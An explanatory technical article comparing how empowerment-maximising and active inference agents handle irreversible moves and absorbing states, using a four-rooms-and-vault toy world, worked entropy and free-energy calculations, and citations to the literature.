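# Irreversible outcomes and option preservation in empowerment and active inference agents

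## Irreversible moves, absorbing states and the two objectives

Empowerment and active inference are two mathematical accounts of how an agent (an animal, a robot, a simulated character) can choose its actions without a task-specific reward signal. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks situations where its actions could have many different effects that it can perceive. An active inference agent acts so that the states it expects to reach match the states it prefers, and so that its observations leave little doubt about which state it is in. The two accounts often lead to similar behaviour, but they can differ over moves that the agent cannot undo, such as walking into a trap, running out of energy or switching itself off.

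Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted to spare designers of adaptive systems from having to write and tune a new utility function, a rule that scores situations, for every system and every task. They drew on behavior seen in many settings. Othello players try to keep many moves available, and people and states pursue money and power, which open up further courses of action. Their maxim was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

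Active inference comes from theoretical neurobiology, where the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it during the 2010s. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its world, and both perceiving and acting are forms of inference with that model. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) presents reinforcement learning, expected utility theory and several other schemes as special cases of active inference that result from ignoring some kind of uncertainty.

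### States, moves and traps

Both theories usually describe the world as a Markov decision process. It specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. Textbook versions also include a reward for each step, which empowerment omits and active inference replaces with preferences. A world is deterministic if each action in a given state has only one possible result. If the agent has to infer the state from incomplete or noisy observations, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process.

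Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, use a small, partially observable world. An agent walks on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The state includes the agent's position and its energy, which is capped at 30 units. Each step uses one unit, and landing on a source that holds food adds 15. Whether a source holds food is a hidden part of the state, and the agent finds out only by going there. At zero energy the agent dies, and "stay" is the only action left.

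An agent's reachable set contains the states it can reach from its current state within a given number of steps. Formal definitions differ, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts only states that the agent can reach with probability 1 in exactly that number of steps. Requiring probability 1 makes no difference in a deterministic world, because the agent can reach any reachable state with certainty. Requiring an exact number of steps makes no difference if the agent can wait, because it can arrive early and stay there for the remaining steps.

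An irreversible transition is a move from one state to another from which the agent can never get back to the first. Put in terms of reachable sets, the old state is missing from the reachable set of the new one, however many steps one allows. This is an all-or-nothing notion. A move that takes one step to make and a thousand to undo counts as reversible, although an agent with only a hundred steps left to live might as well treat it as final. (Side-effect measures, a separate family of methods, include some that grade the loss by how much harder states have become to reach.)

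An absorbing state is a state that an agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. Death at zero energy is an example. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues simulate a cart that balances a pole. The cart enters an absorbing state once the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart hits the end of its track. Modellers build absorbing states in two ways. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remove every action except doing nothing, while Klyubin and colleagues suggest keeping all the actions and giving them the same effect. Both methods restrict where the agent can go in the same way.

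Entering an absorbing state is always irreversible. If the agent moves from a state x into a different state z that is absorbing, z is the only state it can reach from then on, whatever actions it takes, so it can never return to x.

An irreversible move need not lead to an absorbing state. If a one-way door leads from a lobby into a wing of ten connected offices, an agent that goes through it can never return to the lobby, but it can walk among the offices forever, so none of them is absorbing. Similarly, no later action can restore a broken vase, but the agent can still do almost everything else it could do before. Avoiding only absorbing states would therefore still allow many irreversible moves, but an agent that refused all such moves would hardly be able to act.

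Whether a move is irreversible also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state includes a clock that counts steps, every move is irreversible, because the clock never returns to an earlier reading. Breaking a vase doesn't change the state if the modeller has left the vase out. Whether a state is absorbing depends on the same choice. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid world, food keeps appearing and vanishing after the agent starves, so death is absorbing only in the sense that the agent's position and energy stay fixed.

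### Four rooms and a vault

A simple example is a world with four rooms, A, B, C and D, and a vault. At each step, the agent can stay in its room or move to any other room. It can also enter the vault, but only from room A, and the door locks permanently behind it. No action inside the vault lets the agent leave or changes its situation. Every move succeeds, and the agent always knows where it is.

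All moves among the rooms are reversible. The step from A into the vault is irreversible, and the vault is the only absorbing state. While the agent is outside, the vault is in its reachable set, one step from A and two steps from B, C or D. Once the agent is inside, its reachable set contains only the vault.

Given only the layout, the vault could be cold and dark, or it could hold exactly what the agent is looking for. Does an agent stay out because the vault is a trap, or only if it dislikes being there?

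### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment using Claude Shannon's theory of communication. They treat the agent's actions as a message, the world as a noisy channel, and what the agent senses afterwards as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that can get through it, measured in bits.

Let A stand for a sequence of n actions, s for the state in which the agent starts and S′ for the state in which the sequence ends. The n-step empowerment of s is

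Empₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowledge of the actions supplies about the resulting state. One can write it as a difference of two uncertainties:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is the entropy of the resulting state, which measures how uncertain the outcome is when the agent's actions are unknown. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Mutual information is large when the outcome could vary widely and the actions determine which outcome occurs. The horizon n is the number of future steps the agent considers.

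Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states it can reach in n steps. Each action sequence has one certain result, so the formula's second term is zero and empowerment is the maximum entropy of the resulting state. Entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, and the agent could make them so by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing among these at random. With N reachable states, the entropy is then log₂ N.

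Klyubin and colleagues let an agent on an open grid move to any of four neighbouring cells or do nothing at each step. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells: 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. The five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but most end in the same cell as another sequence, and empowerment counts each cell only once.

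Noise lowers empowerment. An agent with two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, has one bit of empowerment if each button always works. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the agent can still bring about both outcomes, but its empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamps light at random, its empowerment is zero, however many buttons it has. Counting reachable states would not capture this difference, which is why the general definition uses mutual information.

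Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. The original definition relates actions to a sensor reading, while later work, such as that of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, often uses the state itself. The two definitions agree when the agent perceives the whole state, but can differ considerably when it doesn't. Klyubin and colleagues placed a pushable box on their grid. If the sensor detected the box's position, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the sensor detected only the agent's position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere.

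The formula uses the distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum to measure how much influence the agent could have, but the agent need not choose its actions from that distribution. Salge and colleagues stress this distinction between potential and behaviour. In practice, an empowerment-maximising agent computes the empowerment of each state it could move to next and goes to the one with the highest value.

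### Expected free energy

Active inference uses two quantities with similar names. Variational free energy concerns the past and present: an agent that minimises it brings its beliefs into line with what it has observed. Expected free energy concerns the future, and it is the quantity that an active inference agent minimises when it chooses actions. Let π be a plan (the literature says "policy"), meaning a sequence of actions. Let s′ be a state that may result from it and o an observation that the agent may then make. For one future step,

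G(π) = D[Q(s′ | π) ‖ P(s′)] + E[H(P(o | s′))]

The first term is called risk and the second ambiguity.

Q(s′ | π) gives the probabilities of the states the agent predicts if it follows the plan. P(s′), the preference distribution, assigns each state a probability that expresses how much the agent wants it, a use of probability peculiar to the framework. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe the predicted distribution as how things are, or will be, and the preference distribution as how they should be for the agent. They also point out that a modeller generally has to fix the preferences in advance, since active inference agents do not usually learn them. A "hard" preference puts nearly all the probability on a single state, and a "soft" one spreads it over several. A modeller can also give the agent a different preference distribution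 for each time step, which amounts to a series of intermediate goals.

Risk here is a technical term for the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between prediction Q and preference P, which is the average of ln(Q/P) over the predicted states. Suppose an agent can end up in a warm hut or a cold one, with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. A plan certain to lead to the warm hut has a risk of −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and one certain to lead to the cold hut has a risk of −ln 0.1, about 2.30. A plan that leads to the warm hut nine times in ten has zero risk, because its predictions match the preferences. Minimising risk therefore means matching the preferred distribution rather than making the favourite outcome certain.

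In a deterministic world, each plan has one certain result at each step, and risk is the negative logarithm of the preference for that result. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that if the agent also sees the full state, minimising discounted expected free energy over an unlimited future makes it behave exactly like a reward maximiser whose reward is the logarithm of the preference. A preference of zero would make the risk infinite, so modellers give unwanted states a small positive probability.

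Ambiguity is the uncertainty H of the observation given the state, averaged over the states the agent predicts. It is low when the plan leads to states with clear observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the example of switching on a light in the dark. In the grid world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, an agent at a food source sees for certain whether that source holds food, but anywhere else its reading of the source is no better than a coin toss. Low ambiguity therefore draws the agent towards the food sources, in addition to any pull from its preferences.

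The formula has several variants. When the agent is still learning the parameters of its model, a third term, novelty, lowers the expected free energy of plans that would help it learn them. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) states the objective in this three-part form. Preferences may also apply to observations instead of states, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) describes both versions among four formulations in the literature. The choice can matter for traps. If a locked vault looked exactly like an ordinary room, preferences over observations would assign both the same risk, but preferences over states could assign them different risks.

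Variants also differ in which time steps they score. Torresan and colleagues add up expected free energy over every step to the horizon, so a disliked state raises the total more the longer the agent remains in it. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* instead scores the state at one future time, usually the end of the plan. The standard version scores sequences of actions fixed in advance. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that it therefore cannot represent later actions that depend on what the agent observes along the way, which recursive evaluation can. The agent then usually samples a plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the plan's expected free energy, so plans with lower G are more likely to be chosen.

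Some theorists see the two objectives as closely related. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that expected free energy without preferences reduces to negative information gain, so minimising it maximises the mutual information between states and observations. Empowerment is also a mutual information, but its first variable is the agent's own actions. For example, an agent reading a weather station gains information about the weather but no control over it. Expected free energy also scores a plan by where it leads, whereas empowerment scores a state by all the plans available there, including those the agent will never carry out.

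The two objectives differ most in a world like the four rooms and the vault, where the agent sees everything and every move succeeds. No plan there has any ambiguity or offers anything to learn, so an active inference agent chooses between plans by its preferences alone. Empowerment in the same world depends on how many destinations the agent can reach, not on the preference distribution.

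## Empowerment: irreversible moves judged by the control they cost

Empowerment does not specify which outcomes are good or bad. Its proponents think an agent can act sensibly without being told, because control over what happens next is useful for almost any purpose. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can say so without imagining how their lives would go either way. Most would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. On this view, these judgements all express a preference for being prepared, and empowerment measures how prepared an agent is.

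There is also a biological argument for empowerment. Natural selection gives animals too little feedback to prepare them for every situation, so an animal would benefit from a general sense of which situations are promising. Klyubin and colleagues hypothesise that one such measure could serve every species. An animal can estimate its empowerment from what its next few actions could do, even if it knows little about the rest of the world or its later needs. The hypothesis requires only that the animal behave as if it calculated channel capacities. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) gives the example of a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and so stands in the middle of the goal.

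For many years, the claim that control is useful whatever the goal rested on examples like these. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of it for worlds with finitely many states. Suppose an agent has learned a set of skills, or ways of behaving that lead to different states. Each state then gets a random reward drawn from the same bell curve, and the agent picks the skill that best suits these rewards. Its average reward is at least about half the mutual information between the skill and the state that follows, when the information is measured in nats (1.44 bits each) and the variance of the rewards equals the number of states. For the best possible set of skills, that mutual information is the agent's empowerment. High empowerment therefore guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown task, as long as no state is more likely to matter than any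 other.

Proponents regard avoiding death as a by-product of seeking control. A dead agent's actions make no difference, so its empowerment is zero, and Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. An agent that seeks control will therefore try not to die, even without an explicit penalty for dying.

### Why a trap has zero empowerment

An agent in an absorbing state z has zero empowerment at any horizon n. Every sequence of n actions leaves it in z with probability 1, so the final state S′ is certain whether or not the actions are known, and H(S′ | z) = H(S′ | A, z) = 0. The mutual information between the actions and the final state is the difference between these two entropies, so it is 0 for every distribution p(a). Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over p(a), so it is also 0.

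Empowerment is zero exactly when every action sequence leads to the same distribution of outcomes. If all the distributions are the same, an observer learns nothing about the result from knowing the actions. If two sequences lead to different distributions, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin transmits some information, so the capacity is positive. States that are not absorbing can also have zero empowerment. A passenger strapped into a moving train has none, though the scenery keeps changing, and a prisoner whose cell will open in ten steps has no five-step empowerment.

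In the world with four rooms and a vault, the agent can reach all five states from room A in one step, so its one-step empowerment there is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From B, C or D it can reach only the four rooms, which gives log₂ 4, or 2.00 bits. In the vault it has log₂ 1, or 0 bits. An agent that maximises one-step empowerment will therefore walk to A and stay there, never entering the vault.

Room A has more empowerment than the other rooms only because of the vault. An agent inside the vault has no empowerment, but being able to enter it adds 0.32 bits to room A. In a three-state example by Jung and colleagues, one action from the second state keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to an absorbing state. The agent's only choice is whether to enter the trap, and that choice gives it one bit of empowerment. Similarly, a junction with doors to eight different sealed vaults has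 3.17 bits of one-step empowerment, because the agent can stay put or enter any of the eight.

### A one-way door to a garden

The vault has zero empowerment because the agent has no choices left there, but many irreversible moves lead to places with plenty of choice. So none of this shows that an empowerment-maximising agent avoids irreversible moves just because they are irreversible.

Suppose room D has a second exit, a one-way door to a garden of eight plots. The door always leads to the same plot, and from any plot the agent can only stay or step to any of the other seven. The table gives the number of states the agent can reach and its empowerment in bits.

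| Where the agent is | One step | Two steps | Three or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 5 (2.32) | 6 (2.58) | 13 (3.70) |
| Room B or C | 4 (2.00) | 6 (2.58) | 13 (3.70) |
| Room D | 5 (2.32) | 13 (3.70) | 13 (3.70) |
| Any garden plot | 8 (3.00) | 8 (3.00) | 8 (3.00) |
| Vault | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |

A one-step agent in D compares 2.32 bits of empowerment in the room with 3.00 bits in the garden, so it goes through the door and permanently loses access to the four rooms and the vault. A two-step agent in the same world, pursuing the same quantity, stays in D because it can reach all 13 states from there: the four rooms, the vault and the eight plots. This gives it 3.70 bits in D, compared with 3.00 in the garden.

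The two-step agent never visits the garden, but the garden accounts for much of its empowerment in D. This is because empowerment does not depend on the agent's current policy, as *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes. Ji and colleagues compare such an agent to a hiker who climbs to a peak from which many trails lead down, and then stays at the top.

### What an unlimited horizon would do

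The example suggests a general rule. The derivation below is the author's own, not from the empowerment literature. It assumes a deterministic world where the agent can reach only finitely many states and can wait in any of them without changing anything.

Let R(s) be the set of states that the agent can reach from s in any number of steps, and let |R(s)| be the number of states in that set. Because the agent can wait, the set of states reachable in n steps grows with n until it equals R(s). The unlimited-horizon empowerment of s is therefore log₂ |R(s)|.

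When the agent moves from s to t, every state it can reach from t was already reachable from s by going through t, so R(t) is a subset of R(s). Empowerment with an unlimited horizon therefore never increases along a path.

Empowerment falls exactly when a move from s to t is irreversible. If the move is reversible, the agent can return from t to s and from there reach everything in R(s), so R(s) and R(t) are equal and empowerment is unchanged. If the move is irreversible, R(s) contains s, because the agent could have waited there, but R(t) does not. R(t) is therefore smaller than R(s), and empowerment falls.

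An agent that maximised this quantity would never make an irreversible move, since waiting would always leave it with more. This supports an argument by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Polani, in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They treat absorbing states as the extreme of a broader range, in which a move is more irreversible the more time and energy it would take to undo. Smashing a jar, for example, is harder to reverse than unscrewing its lid. They argue that high empowerment requires many possible futures, so an empowered agent should avoid death and any other path likely to leave it with fewer options later. The derivation shows that they are right when the horizon is unlimited and there are no chance events, but the garden is a counterexample when the horizon is short. They themselves say that agents will generally act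 differently under short-term and long-term empowerment.

How far empowerment falls depends on the proportion of states the agent loses. Leaving the rooms for the garden lowers empowerment by log₂ (13/8), or 0.70 bits. If the garden had 1,000 plots, the agent would lose the same four rooms and vault, but the drop would be only log₂ (1,005/1,000), or about 0.007 bits. An agent that pursued only empowerment would still refuse to leave. If it also had a task to weigh against empowerment, even a small benefit to the task could outweigh the loss.

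The unlimited horizon also gives the agent no guidance about reversible moves. All four rooms have 3.70 bits of empowerment, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which no place stands out to an agent powerful enough to reach everything from everywhere. The differences in empowerment that draw an agent to the centre of a maze exist only because its horizon is limited, so lengthening the horizon to protect against irreversible loss will at some point erase them.

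### A repair that counts only return trips

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, discuss how empowerment counts traps among the states an agent can reach. One of their simulated agents lives on a pile of earth blocks and can dig but not climb. It usually stays on the surface, because it could not get back up from a hole and would have fewer places to go. Its empowerment on the surface still includes most of the places below, because it could dig down to them. The paper mentions an existing proposal, "sustainable empowerment", which counts a state only if the agent could return from it to where it started, possibly by another route.

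This measure no longer gives room A credit for the vault, so all four rooms have 2.00 bits. It also excludes the garden when the agent is in the rooms, because the agent could not return from it. Once the agent is in the garden, all eight plots count, because it can move freely among them. A sustainable-empowerment agent in D therefore compares 2.00 bits with 3.00 and goes through the one-way door at every horizon. Removing the credit for traps also removes the two-step agent's reason for staying in the rooms. Under sustainable empowerment, an agent will leave any region for good if the next one is larger.

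### Short horizons and greedy steps

In practice, agents have short horizons because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. The block world of Salge and colleagues has twelve actions and a fifteen-step horizon, which makes roughly 15 quadrillion sequences. They try 1,000 of these at random and count the different places where the agent ends up.

Sampling tends to miss options that are hard to reach. If only one random action sequence in 10,000 leads to a certain state, the chance of finding it in 1,000 tries is just under 10 percent. The agent may then lose that state forever without any change in its empowerment estimate. Salge and colleagues see some merit in this bias, because the agent prefers states it can reach in several ways, and a single blocked path would be less likely to cut it off from those. This preference is sensible when obstacles appear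 at random, but it does not protect an emergency exit that few action sequences reach.

A somewhat longer horizon does not always stop the agent from going through the one-way door. Suppose the door opens onto the middle of a vast open grid like the one Klyubin and colleagues used. From D the agent can also reach the four rooms and the vault, but it needs one step to get through the door, which leaves one fewer for the grid. With a horizon of five steps, it can reach 61 states from the grid and 46 from D, so it goes through. With ten steps the figures are 221 and 186, and it still goes through. Each extra step adds more reachable cells from inside the grid than from D. The agent starts to refuse only when its horizon is nearly long enough to reach every corner of the grid.

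Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot detect a "cliff" just beyond its horizon, but they reply that local structure often reflects global structure. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, including those more than ten steps away. Nobody knows in general when this holds, though Salge and colleagues suspect that it depends on how regular the world is. One-way doors are an unfavourable case, because a single irregular spot can cut an agent off from everything it could reach before.

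Another difficulty is that the agent usually moves greedily, choosing the most empowered next state without planning a route. If every neighbouring state has less empowerment than the present one, the agent stays put, even if a much better state lies three steps away.

When chance is involved, the agent picks the action with the highest average empowerment one step later. Chen and Prokopenko (2024) write out this rule in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*. Suppose the door in D leads to the vault half the time and to a garden of 256 connected plots the other half. The garden has 8 bits of empowerment and the vault has none, so the average for going through is 4 bits. Staying in D gives a one-step agent only 2.32 bits, so it goes through. It accepts an even chance of losing all control forever because the rule counts that loss as a zero in the average. The example also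 shows why the derivation above requires a deterministic world. If the agent reaches the garden, its empowerment rises to 8 bits even though it can never go back.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Random sampling makes the estimates noisy, and Salge and colleagues report that the noise helps agents to leave places where every neighbouring state looks worse.
- "Impoverished empowerment", which Salge and colleagues describe in their review, keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and extends those further into the future.
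- Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, group sequences into strategies when they lead to overlapping sets of future states. They combine this with a prediction of later empowerment and call the result soft-horizon empowerment.
- Ji and colleagues replace the greedy rule with a policy that maximises the sum of empowerment over all future steps, with later steps counting for less.

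Summing empowerment over future steps makes the agent plan ahead, but it does not lengthen the horizon of each empowerment value. With one-step values, each step in the small garden adds 3.00 bits and each step in the rooms adds at most 2.32, so an agent in D that sums over its whole future will still go through the one-way door.

### Outcomes count equally

Even with perfect foresight, empowerment would count every reachable state equally. Eight identical patches of grass count for more than four rooms, whatever the rooms contain. Salge and colleagues accept that an empowerment-maximising agent will not seek out a goal that has low empowerment. They recommend other methods for designers with such a goal, and say that how to build one into empowerment is a fully open question.

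Ji and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. They show that if some states are more likely to matter than others, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt to the rewards. Even when all states are equally likely to matter, higher empowerment does not always mean higher average reward. One of their examples compares a starting point from which the agent can reliably choose between two absorbing states with another from which it can aim at any of three but sometimes lands in the wrong one. The first gives more empowerment, but the agent would earn more reward on average from the second. In continuous worlds, where states can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, an agent may have vast numbers of distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same reward.

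These limits matter for irreversible moves, which often trade one set of states for another. Whether the trade is good depends on which states the agent, or anyone else, will need. Empowerment measures only how many states the agent can reach and how reliably it can reach them.

### Losses outside the agent's senses

Empowerment counts only the options that are "available and visible to the organism" (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008, *Keep Your Options Open*). If an agent destroys something that its sensors never register, its empowerment therefore stays the same, even if the damage is permanent. For example, empowerment can discourage an agent from breaking a vase in the next room only if the agent can see the vase and tell whether it is whole.

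Designers sometimes deliberately limit what the agent senses. Salge and colleagues compare outcomes in their block world only by the agent's location, so its empowerment depends only on where it can go. Destroying a block then doesn't reduce its empowerment unless the agent's movement becomes more restricted. An agent that touches lava dies and can no longer move, so an action sequence that kills it halfway still ends at some location. That location adds to the count of outcomes if no other sequence ends there, because location alone doesn't show whether the agent is alive. Empowerment is zero after the agent dies, but while it is alive, the places where it could die may count as options.

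Empowerment also can't distinguish between states if the agent perceives too much. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Every action sequence then leads to a different sensor reading, so empowerment is equally high everywhere. A prisoner who could only press one of two buttons that do nothing, but who remembered each press, would have one bit of empowerment per press. The vault has zero empowerment only because nothing changes there, including the agent's own memory.

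### Energy and time

The derivation for an unlimited horizon assumes that waiting changes nothing. Real agents age and use up energy while they wait, so every action is irreversible in some respect. Including a clock in the state adds the same loss to every action, so that loss cannot help the agent distinguish harmless actions from disastrous ones.

Energy is more informative, because some actions use more of it than others. Suppose an agent on an open grid without food uses one unit per move and none while waiting, and its sensor reports only its position. With an unlimited horizon and five units left, it can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits of empowerment. After one move, it has four units left and can reach 41 cells, or 5.36 bits. Each further move lowers its empowerment further, so it would never move. An agent with a five-step horizon and 100 units at the start has the opposite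 problem, because its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits through its first 95 moves and starts to fall only with the 96th, when the nearest food may already be out of reach.

Empowerment does not itself account for the energy that actions use. Chen and Prokopenko criticize several information-based measures, including empowerment, for expressing a benefit in bits without the physical resources needed to obtain it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) partly addresses this with feasible empowerment, which counts only the action sequences that the agent can complete within its initial budget. The agent's empowerment then falls as its budget shrinks, but only once the budget is too small for some of the sequences within its horizon.

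## Active inference: irreversible moves judged by preferences

An active inference agent judges an irreversible move by how much it prefers the states before and after it, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment resists giving up control, whatever it would get in return.

The argument for this approach is that whether an outcome is bad depends on what happens, not on whether it can be reversed. People deliberately pursue many permanent outcomes, such as removing an infected appendix or eradicating a disease, and an agent that counted permanence against these outcomes would be making a mistake. Some states are terrible even though they are easy to leave, such as having your hand on a hot stove.

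Active inference agents judge irreversible moves by their preferences, which "define the goodness of future outcomes" (*Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, 2021). *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* explains that an animal's preferences represent homeostatic set points, such as a healthy body temperature, which the animal has to stay near to persist. A dead body is far from all of these set points, so active inference counts death as bad for the animal without a separate rule against irreversible moves.

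Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, study tasks that require a permanent choice. The agent can make observations, which carry a penalty but also receive credit for the information they provide, before it takes a "commit" action that ends the episode. In the classic Tiger problem, the agent has to open one of two doors, and a tiger is behind one of them. The penalty for opening the wrong door is ten times the reward for opening the right one, so opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure it is the right one. This threshold depends only on the two payoffs, with no adjustment for the choice being final.

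### From expected free energy to reward

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the match between active inference and reward maximisation, which holds in a world without chance or hidden states, for an agent that plans recursively. Such an agent assumes that it will also choose well at every later step, and it multiplies the cost of each further step by a discount γ slightly below 1. The lowest expected free energy it can achieve from state s is then

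G(s) = min over a of E[ln Q(s′ | s, a) − ln P(s′) + γ G(s′)]

Q and P are again the prediction and the preference, and there is no ambiguity term because the agent sees the full state. If each action has only one possible result, Q is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which leaves

G(s) = min over a of [−ln P(s′) + γ G(s′)]

At each step, the agent incurs a penalty of −ln P(s′), where P(s′) is its preference for the state s′ it enters. Treating ln P(s′) as the reward and reversing the signs gives the Bellman equation, the standard equation for the most reward an agent can collect from each state. The rewards are never positive, because no probability exceeds 1. This doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as it keeps receiving a reward at every step, because adding the same constant to all rewards then leaves those choices unchanged.

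Suppose an agent's preferences rate all living states equally and death much lower. Each step alive then adds the same penalty, and each step dead adds a larger one. The agent therefore minimises its total penalty by staying alive as long as possible, but only because someone gave death a low preference.

The match with reward maximisation also means that small differences in preference have large effects. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made a food source very slightly more attractive than the rest of a grid, their agent settled on that location. In a deterministic world, the agent scores one certain state at a time, and the state with the highest preference always gets the best score. An agent with nearly uniform preferences therefore doesn't spread its time nearly evenly, even though the theory describes it as matching a preferred distribution.

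Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) show how to do the opposite conversion, from rewards to preferences, in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. The preference for a state is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the state's reward and β sets how strongly the agent cares about reward. A designer can therefore write any finite reward function as a preference distribution, including one that rewards a permanent outcome.

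### When the agent enters the vault

In the world with four rooms and a vault, suppose the agent likes the four rooms equally and gives the vault a preference of v. Preferences sum to 1, so each room has (1 − v)/4. An agent in room A that picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy enters the vault exactly when v > (1 − v)/4, or v > 1/5, and is indifferent when v = 1/5.

If the vault has a preference of 0.6, each room has 0.1. Each step in the vault adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, to the total the agent minimizes, and each step in a room adds −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. Over ten steps, the total is 5.1 nats if the agent enters the vault at once and 23.0 if it stays outside. If it starts in room B, stepping into A adds 2.3 nats and nine steps in the vault add 4.6. The total of 6.9 is still below 23.0, so the agent walks to the vault from there as well.

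The agent incurs the vault's per-step penalty ten times because it can't leave, but permanence adds no separate term. If the vault had a door back to room A, the agent would still enter and stay, and the total would still be 5.1 nats. If the preference for the vault were 0.1, the agent would stay out whether or not the door locked. The 1/5 threshold is also the same whether an agent in room A plans one step ahead or a thousand.

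Permanence does affect the decision when the agent would later want to leave. Suppose that room A leads to a pleasant antechamber instead of the vault, and that one step later the agent falls into a pit it cannot leave. The preferences are 0.3 for the antechamber, 0.02 for the pit and 0.17 for each room. An agent that plans one step ahead compares 1.20 nats in the antechamber with 1.77 in a room and goes in. An agent that plans two steps ahead adds 3.91 for the pit, compares the total of 5.12 with 3.54 for two steps in a room, and stays out. A short horizon can therefore lead either kind of agent into a trap, although the active inference agent looks ahead to check later outcomes against its preferences and the empowerment-maximising agent does so to count what it could still reach.

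The threshold assumes that the agent always takes the plan with the lowest G, but many active inference agents choose plans at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−G). For a single step in this world, exp(−G) equals the preference itself. If the vault has a preference of 0.05 and each room has 0.2375, an agent that plans one step ahead will enter the vault on 5 percent of its turns in room A. If it starts in A and keeps choosing this way, it will lock itself in after 77 steps on average, even though it prefers every room to the vault. A rule that favors low-G plans more strongly makes this mistake rarer. But the agent can't leave the vault after a single mistake, and it will eventually make one if its chance of doing so always stays above some fixed positive value.

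### The entropy of future states

Some proponents say that active inference keeps options open. Da Costa and colleagues rewrite the risk term as the expected surprise of future states (how badly those states fit the agent's preferences) minus their entropy. Minimising risk therefore favours high entropy. They prove that when preferences are extremely strong, the agent picks, from the plans with the most expected reward, the one with the highest entropy of future states. They describe this as leaving options open, and cite Klyubin and colleagues for the phrase.

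Empowerment measures the variety that the agent controls, whereas the entropy in Da Costa and colleagues' formula is the uncertainty that remains, due to chance, once the agent has settled on a plan. In the four rooms every plan has a certain result, so this entropy is zero and gives the agent no reason to avoid the vault.

When moves can have random outcomes, the term can even favour a trap. Suppose there are two sealed vaults, each with a preference of 0.3, and four rooms with 0.1 each. The agent can enter a particular vault, or take a chute that drops it into one of the two at random. The first-step penalty is 1.20 nats for entering a particular vault and ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51 nats, for the chute. The difference is the entropy of the chute's outcome, ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The agent therefore takes the chute, and has no options once it lands in either vault. Da Costa and colleagues define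 what they mean as the agent committing as little as possible to a specified sequence of states. That describes the chute reasonably well, but it doesn't cover what the agent can do after it lands.

### The cost of an absorbing state

An agent that never stops counting needs a finite figure for the cost of spending forever in one state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote derive it for death by starvation in their grid world. Let g⁺ be the cost of one step in the absorbing state, which is minus the log preference, and let G⁺ be the total. After one step, the agent faces the same total again, discounted by γ:

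G⁺ = g⁺ + γ G⁺

so that

G⁺ = −ln P(death) / (1 − γ)

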